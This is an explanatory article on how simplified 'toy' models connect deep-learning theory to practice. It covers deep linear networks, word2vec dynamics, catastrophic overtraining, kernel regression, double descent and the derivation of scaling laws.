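# How toy models connect theory and practice in deep learning

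## What a toy model is and how it is tested

A toy model of a neural network is a network, a dataset or both that researchers have simplified until they can calculate or fully explain its behaviour. The term comes from physics, where simplified models of magnets, atoms and pendulums have long helped people understand real ones. Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains networks of many layers, needs such models because engineers found most of its methods by trial and error, and no general theory explains why they work as well as they do.

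### Training, and why nobody can solve it for a real network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives the output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows.

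The weights start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. Training improves them with data, here a collection of photographs with the right answers attached. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on those examples. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. The computer then moves all the weights a little way in the downhill direction:

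θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If η is too large the steps overshoot, and if it is too small training is slow. In practice each step usually uses a small random batch of the data, a variant called stochastic gradient descent. Theorists often study the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights follow a smooth path, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), known as gradient flow. This is easier to solve because ordinary calculus applies to it.

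*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), which argues for a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics, points out that researchers can read the equations of motion directly and record every weight at every step. The obstacle, it argues, is complexity. In a large language model, the single line above stands for hundreds of billions of equations, one per weight. Each weight's slope depends on the current values of the other weights and on trillions of words and word fragments of training text, for which nobody has a simple mathematical description. Training runs these equations forward on a computer, but one run gives the outcome for only one set of choices. It doesn't explain why that outcome occurred or show what a different learning rate would have done.

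### Solvable models, in physics and in AI

A model is solvable if it has an exact formula, or a small closed set of equations, for the quantity of interest, such as the loss after t steps. Some toy models are solvable, while others are only small enough for researchers to analyze completely.

The Ising model of magnetism is the standard example of a toy model from physics. Iron loses its magnetism above a critical temperature. The model replaces the metal with a row or grid of arrows that each point up or down. Neighbouring arrows have lower energy when they agree, and heat disturbs the agreement. Ernst Ising published the solution for a single row in 1925 (EPJ B special issue, *100 Glorious Years of the Ising Model*). The row has no transition at any temperature above absolute zero, but in a two-dimensional grid, which Lars Onsager later solved, the arrows line up below a critical temperature.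 The model can therefore leave out nearly everything about iron and still explain how its magnetism appears, but reducing the grid to a row removes the transition. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Cartoon Picture of Magnets That Has Transformed Science* (2020), researchers have since applied the model to earthquakes, proteins, brains and racial segregation.

AI researchers can simplify the data as well as the network, whereas physicists have to take nature's data as they are. Ziming Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (February 2026) therefore distinguishes four combinations, in which the data and the network are each either simplified or not.

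| | Simple data | Complex data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Deriving how "sparse attention" arises, in which a network learns to draw on only a few parts of its input | Fitting real data with a network that has a symmetry built in, to test whether the data have that symmetry |
| Complex network | Zeyuan Zhu's *Physics of LLMs*, which gives real language models carefully controlled artificial tasks | Mainstream AI, such as an image generator trained on photographs |

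Liu counts everything except the bottom right corner as a toy model. This definition is broad, since it includes Zhu's language models, which nobody can solve on paper. They offer control instead, because the experimenter knows exactly what the data contain.

### How the older theory lost touch with practice

Before deep learning took over, theorists had a well-developed account of learning that addressed a different question, namely when a model that fits its training examples will also do well on new ones. The answer depended on the model class, which is the set of all functions the network could compute under some setting of its weights. The capacity of a class measures how flexibly it can fit any set of examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central theorem, which says that if the capacity is finite and the sample is large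 enough, then with high probability every function in the class has nearly the same error on the training examples as on new ones. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower. This formalizes the familiar advice that a straight line through scattered points is safer than a curve that wiggles through all of them.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* how little this guarantee explains about deep networks. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, with a random one, so that there was no relation between photographs and labels to learn. They then trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. A small version of the image network Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 9.78% on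 the test photographs, which is about chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but it scored 85.75% on the test. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

A bound that depends only on the network, the training method and the number of examples has the same value for both CIFAR-10 runs, because all three were identical. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points. The bound must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points with true labels too, where the real gap was about 14, so it is correct but almost uninformative.

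Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, closely matches the experiment. It assigns a random label of +1 or −1 to each example, finds the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and averages the agreement over many draws. A network that can fit any random labels scores about 1, the maximum, so the measure can't explain the network's good results on real labels. Zhang and colleagues found that uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's result can shift when someone swaps one example, can't explain them either, because it too ignores the labels. The usual methods of restraining a network also didn't account for the results. The network reached 85.75% without them, and adding weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and random cropping of the images raised this only to 89.05%.

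The theorems are still true. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that real networks do not meet the theorems' conditions, and that a guarantee covering every possible distribution of data does not rule out a flexible network doing well on the particular data people care about. An explanation therefore has to include two things the guarantee leaves out, the structure of the data and which of the many perfect fits training picks.

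Zhang and colleagues began to study this with a toy model, a linear model with at least as many weights as examples. Such a model generally has infinitely many perfect fits to the training data. They showed that stochastic gradient descent, starting from zero, finds the fit whose weights have the smallest norm, or overall size. This suggested that a smaller norm might make a fit better at predicting new data. But when they tested the idea on a set of handwritten digits, an extra step of image processing raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. Although they had solved the toy model exactly, the explanation it suggested did not correctly predict which model would do better.

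### The cycle from observation to test

*Physics of AI* (Liu, January 2026) describes research on networks as a loop of experiments, observations, hypotheses and further experiments. Toy models add a mathematical step to this loop. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recounts a case from earlier work that shows the whole cycle.

1. Observe a behaviour in networks that people actually use. Large language models sometimes gain an ability abruptly as they get more data or more weights, which researchers call emergence.
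2. Strip the setting down to the parts that might produce it. Here that meant a list of separate skills, some of which the data call for far more often than others. The toy model gets each skill ready-made, as a function g_k(x), and only has to learn how heavily to use it: f(x) = Σ a_k b_k g_k(x), where a_k and b_k are trainable weights.
3. Solve it. Under gradient flow each product a_k b_k follows its own S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then rising fast, then level. Common skills rise early and rare ones late.
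4. Derive something measurable. The researchers chose skill strength, the degree to which the network's output correlates with a given skill.
5. Measure it in a more realistic network. They trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, with no ready-made skills, on tasks that ask whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. After they had calibrated the formula on the first skill alone, it tracked the rise of the later ones as training time, data and network size grew.
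6. Revise. The puzzle was why a model with ready-made skills should describe a network that has to discover them. Nam and colleagues answer that when skills differ enough in frequency, the network nearly finishes learning one before it starts on the next, so the skills barely interfere.

The match is good, but step 5 did not fully return to step 1, because a two-layer network on artificial puzzles is much closer to the toy model than to a language model. For language models, the S-shaped curves are a candidate explanation, and testing it would take another round of the cycle.

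### Four kinds of result

The weakest result a toy model can produce is a retrodiction, a derivation of something researchers had already observed. It is weak because the theorist knows the answer while deciding what to leave out, and several quite different models may produce the same curve. *Quick paper review* (2026), a critical review on the Alignment Forum, complains that most work in learning mechanics has stopped at retrodiction.

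A quantitative match is a stricter test because the numbers have to agree as well as the general shape. Liu admits to settling for matching trends on lazy days, but gives an example of a quantitative match. Some networks show grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after they have fitted the training examples. Liu and colleagues found that the time this takes is inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay, a claim so specific that even one measurement far from the predicted value would count against it. A match is also stronger evidence when the theorist adjusted few numbers to get it, so calibrating a model on one skill and then predicting the others is better than fitting every curve separately.

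A new prediction that experiment confirms is stronger evidence still, because nobody can tune a model to fit a measurement that does not yet exist. One family of candidate predictions began with linear networks. Simon and colleagues describe how theorists noticed that a certain difference between the weights of neighbouring layers in these networks stays constant under gradient flow. The theorists traced this to a symmetry in the equations, then used other symmetries to work out which quantities should stay constant in nonlinear networks and how ordinary training should slowly change them. Anyone can check these predictions by logging the weights during training.

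A rule or tool that practitioners use ranks highest. The best-known case is a recipe for finding a good learning rate on a small network and carrying it over to a much wider one. *Quick paper review* treats this recipe as the exception to its complaint, but adds that one can also reach such recipes by experiment or with simple toy models, without the larger theory. That objection is fair, and it shows a limit of the ranking, because a rule can be useful even when the explanation behind it is wrong or unnecessary. Most toy models fall short of this top rank. Liu, in *When should I use physics of AI?* (February 2026), places them on the third of five levels of research, one below the ability to work out the best settings for a stated goal.

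### How transfer fails, and a remedy

A toy model can mislead even when it is perfectly understood. The behaviour it shows may be absent from the large model because the simplification created it. The behaviour may also occur in the large model but have a different cause, which is harder to notice because the curves look alike. Or it may matter in a small network but become negligible as the network grows. A toy model can also lack something the real network has. Simon and colleagues give the example of networks simplified to be linear in their weights. These cannot learn new features of the data, so predictions based on them often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

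Liu accepts most of this. In *How to ground your ideas?* (March 2026), Liu writes that a toy model offers one possible mechanism, which may differ from the real one, and that it is sensible to test an explanation by altering the model until the explanation fails. *What's the difference* (January 2026) distinguishes behaviours that grow in larger models, behaviours that shrink, and behaviours that turn into something else. Liu bets on growth and transformation, and would side more firmly with those who believe in scaling if everything turned out to shrink. Liu also argues that small-scale mechanisms must in principle explain large-scale behaviour, since people know every weight and every update rule. That is probably right, but it implies only that an explanation exists, and Liu admits to having no clue yet how, in general, to find one simple enough to use.

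The practical remedy, which Liu calls interpolation, is to build a series of intermediate cases between the toy model and the real one, changing one feature at a time. If the behaviour changes between two cases, the feature that differs between them is the one to investigate. In one of Liu's examples, an image generator behaved oddly on CIFAR-10. A student reproduced the behaviour with a small network and two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same, and the measurement that worked in the toy setting did not work in the real one. Liu advised keeping the full-size network and cutting the data to ten images, one per category. In another example, a student's artificial dataset failed to reproduce a behaviour, even after the student made it more complex. The real data turned out to have an adjustable parameter of their own, so the student could start from the real case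 and simplify it.

Liu outlines both examples without figures, so they illustrate the method more than they prove it. Changing one feature at a time can also miss an effect that needs two features together. Liu concedes that universities cannot afford to train the largest models, which are at the far end of the path, and asks the companies that can to release the models or at least publish what they observe in them.

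## Deep linear networks and learning in steps

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear function between them. The smallest version has two layers:

f(x) = W₂W₁x

The matrix W₁ holds the weights from the input to a hidden layer, and W₂ holds the weights from the hidden layer to the output. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so this network can compute only what a single layer can. But it learns differently, because the slope for each weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gave formulas for how such networks learn, and many later papers build on them.

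### Solving the two-layer network

Two matrices summarize the training data. Σxx records how the inputs vary together, and Σyx records how the outputs vary with the inputs. When the loss is the squared error, gradient flow gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The bracket is the part of the input-output relation that the network has not yet captured. Each layer appears in the other's equation, which makes the pair hard to solve from arbitrary starting weights, so Saxe and colleagues made two assumptions.

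They first assumed whitened inputs, meaning that every input component has the same variance and no two are correlated. Σxx is then the identity matrix and drops out, leaving Σyx to describe the whole task. The singular value decomposition splits Σyx into independent modes. Each mode pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. If the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, which differ in many properties, and a weak one might separate two kinds of bird.

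They also assumed small starting weights that are already aligned with the modes, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes then do not interact, and two numbers describe each one, its weight a into the hidden layer and its weight b out of it:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

The product u = ab is the strength the network currently gives the mode. The difference a² − b² never changes, which is the simplest case of the constant quantities described in the previous section. If a and b start equal they therefore stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

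du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of a population that grows towards a limit. Its solution, starting from u₀, is

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

This is the S-shaped curve of the emergence model in the previous section. It starts nearly flat because the growth rate of u is at first proportional to u, and it levels off at s. A mode reaches half its final strength at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), so stronger modes finish earlier.

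Suppose a task has one mode of strength 4 and one of strength 1, and both start at u = 0.001.

| | 10% learned | Half learned | 99% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mode (s = 4) | t = 0.76 | t = 1.04 | t = 1.61 |
| Weak mode (s = 1) | t = 2.35 | t = 3.45 | t = 5.75 |

When the strong mode is 99% learned, the weak one has reached about 2% of its final strength. Each mode contributes ½(s − u)² to the loss, so the loss begins near 8.5, drops to about 0.5, stays there for a while and then drops to zero. On the plateau the network is close to a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat in every direction but still falls along a few.

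A single layer trained on the same data has no such plateau. Its weight w for each mode follows dw/dt = s − w, with the solution w = s(1 − e^(−t)). Both modes are half learned at t = 0.69, because the time this takes doesn't depend on the strength s. The data and the loss are the same as before, so the steps come from multiplying two layers together.

### First tests

Nobody aligns weights with the modes in practice, because that would require decomposing the data before training. Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations that started from small random weights. They generated 32 items with 1,000 properties each from a branching tree, so that items on nearby branches shared more properties. The simulated curves had the predicted shape but lagged somewhat behind the prediction, because modes that start out of alignment compete. A network with tanh, a smooth nonlinear function,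 behaved much like the linear one, though Saxe and colleagues warned that the similarity was probably specific to the task.

The theory also produced a method for choosing starting weights. If the weight matrices are random but orthogonal, meaning they rotate their inputs without stretching them, a deep linear network's learning time does not grow with its depth. Saxe and colleagues showed that these starting weights also help gradients pass undistorted through deep nonlinear networks, if the weights are scaled to offset the damping effect of the nonlinear function.

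The stepwise order also suggested a way to model child development. Psychologists had long used nonlinear networks to simulate how children learn to tell broad categories apart before narrow ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) used deep linear networks instead, in which the broad distinctions are the strong modes and so are learned first. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review, this approach reproduces a range of developmental findings, but only qualitatively. These are retrodictions in the previous section's ranking, since the findings came before the model.

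### Word embeddings from Wikipedia

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) carried out a stricter, quantitative test on real data. They studied word2vec, a 2013 algorithm that gives every word a vector, called its embedding. Training raises the inner product of two vectors, a measure of how closely they align, when their words occur near each other in text, and lowers it for words paired at random. The resulting vectors can complete analogies by arithmetic. For example, king − man + woman is close to queen.

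The word2vec loss contains the term log(1 + e^(−z)) for words that occur together and log(1 + e^z) for random pairs, where z is the inner product. Karkada and colleagues replaced these with their approximations near z = 0, which are proportional to z²/4 − z and z²/4 + z once the constants are dropped. They also gave each word one vector where word2vec trains two, and weighted the loss so that every pair of words counts equally. The loss then becomes, up to constants, the squared distance between two matrices:

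L = ‖WWᵀ − M‖²

The rows of W are the word vectors. In the simplest version of the weighting, the target is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_iP_j is how often they would do so by chance. An entry of M is 0 for a pair that meets exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that meets three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never meets.

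The rest of the mathematics follows Saxe and colleagues. The modes are the eigenvectors of M, and each grows along an S-shaped curve to its own strength λ in a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/u₀). Because each input is a single word, the derivation needs no assumption about how language is distributed. Karkada and colleagues also argued that small random starting weights give the same result as aligned ones, but they did not fully prove part of that argument.

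They trained both word2vec and the simplified model on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions per vector. They also computed the best vectors directly from M, without training. For comparison, they computed vectors the same way from two older candidates for the target: pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of P_ij/(P_iP_j), and PMI with its negative values set to zero.

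| Source of the vectors | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% |
| Computed directly from M | 66.3% |
| Computed from PMI without negative values | 50.6% |
| Computed from PMI | 8.4% |

Word2vec would learn PMI if its vectors had unlimited dimensions. Computing 200-dimensional vectors from PMI fails badly, because its logarithm approaches minus infinity for words that almost never appear together, and those pairs dominate the fit. M avoids this problem because its entries never go below −2. Theorists already knew that word2vec compresses some matrix of word statistics, but not which compressed version it learns. The solution of the simplified model closely approximates that version.

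The solution also shows what the strongest modes mean. The top three correspond to biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia, while the hundredth has no clear meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman", or between a verb's past tense and its participle, is spread over a few strong modes. As training adds modes, such a difference first becomes clearer and then noisier, because the weak modes add mostly noise. Korchinski and Bahri (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explained the analogies with a model of the text's word statistics. The model accounts for why the analogy between king and queen survives even after someone deletes every sentence pairing the words involved.

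This is a quantitative match on real text, with almost nothing adjusted to fit. However, word2vec is a two-layer linear network, so the experiment tested the simplified loss but did not show whether nonlinear networks learn the same way. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applied the same mathematics to predicting the next word and found that one way of weighting the squared error makes the network learn all the modes at the same time. Learning in steps therefore requires a suitable loss as well as two layers.

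### Dormant and active neurons

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) extended stepwise learning to two-layer networks in general, including nonlinear ones. Because a neuron with very small weights contributes almost nothing to the output, they call it dormant and approximate training by repeating two steps.

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that maximizes its utility, which is the average agreement between the neuron's output and the error that remains. Its weights also grow, but far more slowly than they turn, so the loss hardly changes.
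2. The first neuron to accumulate enough utility becomes active. All the active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and so gives every dormant neuron a new utility for the next round.

The procedure predicts which feature the network learns next, when it learns it, and how far the loss drops. For diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, Kunin and colleagues proved that the procedure matches gradient flow exactly in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. For the full two-layer linear network, it gives the order in which the network learns its modes, one at a time. For a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models), it recovers a result that others had derived separately.

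Their fourth case is the only one with nonlinear neurons, which square their inputs. The network adds numbers on a clock face, a task covered in a later section. Kunin and colleagues encoded the numbers with three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves in that order, close to the predicted times. Stepwise learning therefore does not depend on linear neurons. However, the example has only 18 neurons, and the analysis treats them as switching on in groups, which the original procedure does not allow for. Kunin and colleagues add that the method covers only two layers, and that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps. Many small steps at different times could add up to a smooth curve, but then the curve alone can't confirm the theory.

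### Catastrophic overtraining

The most striking practical claim to come out of this work is that more pre-training can make a large language model worse after fine-tuning. Developers pre-train a model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. They generally assume that more pre-training gives a better final model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported the harmful effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* and called it catastrophic overtraining. According to *Beyond benchmarks*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, the researchers first conceived of the effect through stylized models and then looked for it at scale.

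Their theory uses the two-layer linear network. Pre-training adds modes one at a time, in order of strength. Suppose that someone then disturbs every weight with random noise of variance γ², in a network whose layers are d neurons wide. In each layer, the weights that carry a mode of strength s have a squared size of s. Noise in the other layer gets multiplied by them, so a learned mode adds 2dγ²s to the expected error. Learning the mode removes s² from the error. It is therefore worth learning only if

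s > 2dγ²

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a mode of strength 4 removes 16 from the disturbed network's error and adds 2. Learning a mode of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1, so the error would have been lower if pre-training had stopped before that mode. Because the network learns modes from strongest to weakest, every mode after some point increases the error.

Fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly than noise does, but a similar argument applies. Springer and colleagues assumed that the new task has the same modes with different strengths. A mode that pre-training has not reached stays near zero strength, because its growth is proportional to its size. A mode that the network has learned moves from its old strength to its new one, which adds the square of the difference to the error on the original task. Longer pre-training therefore means that fine-tuning can change more modes. If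 fine-tuning runs to completion, a mode does net harm to the original task when its new strength is more than double the old one. A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights delays the damage but also makes the network learn the new task less well.

Springer and colleagues tested the idea on a real language model, OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights and whose developers published copies saved during training. They fine-tuned copies from different stages on a set of instructions and replies, choosing the best learning rate for each and averaging over three runs. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterward, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and by about 2% on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy did about as well as one trained on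 only 1.5 trillion.

The effects were small and did not appear everywhere. A model with 7 billion weights showed none up to 3 trillion tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B to handle images, it kept improving at that task while getting worse at some others. The comparison was also confounded, because all the copies came from a single training run in which the learning rate fell steadily, so the copies with more tokens had also trained at lower rates. Springer and colleagues removed this confound by training small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models with more pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to these models, but when the researchers tuned the rate for each model, overtraining appeared on only some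 tasks.

Later work supports the effect but casts doubt on its proposed cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that forgetting also grows during the pre-training of other models. One of them, SmolLM3-3B, was trained at a constant learning rate for most of its run and at a falling rate only near the end. Forgetting jumped when the rate began to fall, and so did an estimate of sharpness, the curvature of the loss at the current weights. When sharpness is higher, a given change in the weights raises the loss more. This timing counts against the original linear argument, because if the steady addition of weak modes were the main cause, forgetting should have grown during the long constant phase too.

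Rofin and colleagues also use a toy model, a diagonal linear network that starts with pre-trained features. Fine-tuning it with large steps erases features that the new task does not need, while small steps leave them mostly intact. They acknowledge that their evidence linking the falling learning rate to sharpness is correlational. Their account also doesn't fully explain why more tokens led to more damage in the small models of Springer and colleagues, where every run ended at a learning rate of zero. Longer runs spend more steps at low rates, which may be part of the reason.

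Experiments that change the training method bear on the dispute more directly. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), who include three of the original researchers, pre-trained models with a method that seeks flatter regions of the loss. In a model with 60 million weights, this cut forgetting by 80% after fine-tuning on computer code, and the advantage grew with the number of pre-training tokens. They also took a billion-weight model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with the method on another 50 billion. Forgetting was 31% lower than with the standard method after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% lower after compressing the weights to 4 bits each. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay also helped, even where they made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning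 Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) dropped the decay altogether and also got better models after fine-tuning, including in a test with 2 trillion tokens.

Curvature is therefore probably a large part of the explanation, though not all of it. Springer and colleagues had already found that large changes to the weights do more damage than curvature predicts. The linear model helped researchers find a real effect and a useful question, but its mechanism seems at best an incomplete explanation.

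### Should linear models come first?

Nam and colleagues argue that researchers should fully explore the limits of layered linear models before adding nonlinear functions. Their reason is that the feedback between layers explains several phenomena that people usually attribute to nonlinearity or complicated data, including the emergence of skills described in the previous section. This feedback arises because the size of one layer's weights sets how fast the other layer changes. They also trace grokking, and the difference between lazy and rich training, to an imbalance between the sizes of the layers' weights.

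Nam and colleagues also use neural collapse as an example. After long enough training, an image classifier's last hidden layer represents all photographs in a category by nearly the same vector, so ten categories use only about ten of the hundreds of available directions. In a linear network with small starting weights, the conserved difference between the layers stays near zero, which forces both layers to use the same number of directions. The output layer needs only one per category, so the hidden layer uses no more than that. Nam and colleagues call this derivation informal and extend it to nonlinear networks by analogy.

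Three limitations weaken the case. One is that clear steps depend on small starting weights. In the worked example above, when the strong mode is half learned, the weak mode has reached under 1% of its strength if u starts at 0.001, but 22% if u starts at 0.1, so the steps blur together. Theorists have exact solutions for some larger starting weights, but only when the layers differ in size in a particular uniform way. This limitation is sometimes less serious in practice. Karkada and colleagues found that their formula held up well with word2vec's usual starting weights.

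Real data are also rarely whitened, and this can change the order of learning. In a diagonal linear network, how fast a mode is learned depends on its strength multiplied by the variance of its input. A feature of strength 4 with an input variance of 0.1 is therefore learned after a feature of strength 1 with an input variance of 1. When inputs are correlated, the modes interact and this simple formula fails. Kunin and colleagues proposed a more general formula for two-layer linear networks. It agreed well with their simulations, but they left it as a conjecture.

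The most serious limitation is that a linear network can't represent a nonlinear function. For example, suppose the output is the product of two inputs that are each +1 or −1 at random. Each input is uncorrelated with the product, so Σyx is zero. The task therefore has no modes, and the theory predicts that the network will learn nothing, whereas a small ReLU network can learn the task easily. The emergence model of Nam and colleagues avoids this problem by supplying such functions ready-made, so it doesn't explain how a network finds them. Their advice is therefore sound for studying when a network learns something, but much weaker for studying what it can discover. Some theorists are trying to extend the linear approach to nonlinear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), for example, studies ReLU networks using linear modules whose training it can calculate exactly.

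## Linear regression and the scaling of loss with data and size

The deep linear networks of the previous section are linear in their inputs but not in their weights. Theorists also use the opposite simplification, which keeps a network's nonlinear response to its inputs and makes it linear in its weights. Training then becomes linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. Linear regression is simple enough that theorists can derive formulas for how the loss depends on the number of examples and the number of weights, the two quantities that developers increase when they build a larger language model.

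### How a network becomes a regression

If training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the output well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient here is that of the output, not the loss. Its components depend on x in a complicated way but stay the same throughout training. They therefore act as features, and training only adjusts their coefficients.

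Take a single neuron, f(x) = a tanh(wx), whose two weights both start at 1. The approximation is

f(x) ≈ tanh(x) + (a − 1) tanh(x) + (w − 1) x(1 − tanh²(x))

This is still a curve in x, but a and w now only multiply fixed functions.

Under gradient flow on the squared error, the output for any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The sum runs over the training examples, and f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the current error on example i. The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs by how much correcting the output for x′ changes the output for x. Regression based on such a similarity function is called kernel regression. Simon and colleagues point out that a network's architecture determines its kernel, so theorists can use the kernel to work out which functions that architecture learns easily.

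The kernel also has modes, each a pattern across the inputs with a strength η. The network's error in that pattern shrinks as e^(−ηt). The network again learns strong modes fastest, but its error doesn't plateau as the deep linear network's does, because the rate of learning doesn't depend on how much the network has already learned.

The approximation holds throughout training for very wide networks with suitably scaled outputs. Theorists call these networks lazy, and the next section covers them. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear in the weights.

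### Why more data can make a model worse

Suppose that the correct answer is a weighted sum of P inputs plus random noise of variance σ², and that the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, meaning independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A regression finds the weights that best fit n examples. The excess error is the average squared gap between its predictions on new inputs and the noise-free answers. If n is greater than P + 1, this is

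excess error = σ²P / (n − P − 1)

With P = 100 weights, the excess error is about 1.0σ² at n = 200 examples and 11σ² at n = 110. When there are barely more examples than weights, some combinations of the inputs hardly vary in the training data. Fitting the noise then requires very large weights on those combinations, which cause large errors on new inputs.

With fewer examples than weights, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm, as the first section explained. If ‖w‖² is the squared size of the true weights, its excess error is

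excess error = (1 − n/P)‖w‖² + σ²n / (P − n − 1)

The first term is the signal the model misses, because n examples reveal only n of the P directions. The second is the noise it fits. The values below are for P = 100, ‖w‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.1.

| Examples | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error | 0.91 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Going from 50 examples to 90 nearly doubles the error. As n grows, the error falls, climbs to a peak where n is close to P, and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Adding features to the model while keeping the number of examples fixed can produce a similar peak. The older theory of capacity described in the first section gave reason to expect the rise towards the peak, but not the second fall.

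Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, derive these results (in a large-size version without the −1) and many others from one equation. They consider ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to discourage large weights. Their result is that a random training set has the same effect on the average fit as a larger penalty κ applied to unlimited data, where

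κ (1 − (1/n) Σ η_k/(η_k + κ)) = λ

and η_k is the strength of mode k. The model learns modes much stronger than κ and misses those much weaker. When all strengths equal 1 and nobody adds a penalty, so that λ = 0, the equation gives κ = 0 if there are more examples than weights, and κ = P/n − 1 if there are fewer. Extra weights therefore restrain the model as a deliberate penalty would, which is why the error falls on the far side of the peak. Physicists call the replacement of a parameter by an effective value renormalization.

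The same theory predicts several peaks when the modes fall into groups of very different strengths, even if the labels contain no noise. Atanasov and colleagues simulated a task with 10 modes of strength 1, 100 of strength 0.01 and 10,000 of strength 0.00001. Modes the model could not yet learn acted as noise for the ones it was learning.

The ratio of the error on new data to the error on the training data is (κ/λ)², and κ can be estimated from the training data alone, so the error on new data can be estimated without a test set. According to Atanasov and colleagues, earlier researchers used this to predict accurately how the error of kernel regression falls with more data, using the kernel of a real pretrained network. The formulas assume Gaussian inputs, but in high dimensions many other kinds of data with the same variances and correlations give the same answer, though this can fail in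 low dimensions.

### Deriving a scaling law

The loss of a language model falls along a remarkably regular curve as developers add weights and data. The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is a floor that no model can get below, because the next word of a text is never fully predictable.

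Regression gives a simple reason why such a power law might appear. Suppose that n examples are enough to learn the n strongest modes and no others, and that mode k carries an amount of signal k^−(1+α). The remaining loss is the signal in all the modes after the nth:

Σ_{k>n} k^−(1+α) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(1+α) dk = n^−α / α

The loss above the floor therefore falls as n^−α. For language models, α is often around 0.1. At that value, using ten times as much data leaves 10^−0.1, or about 79%, of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data.

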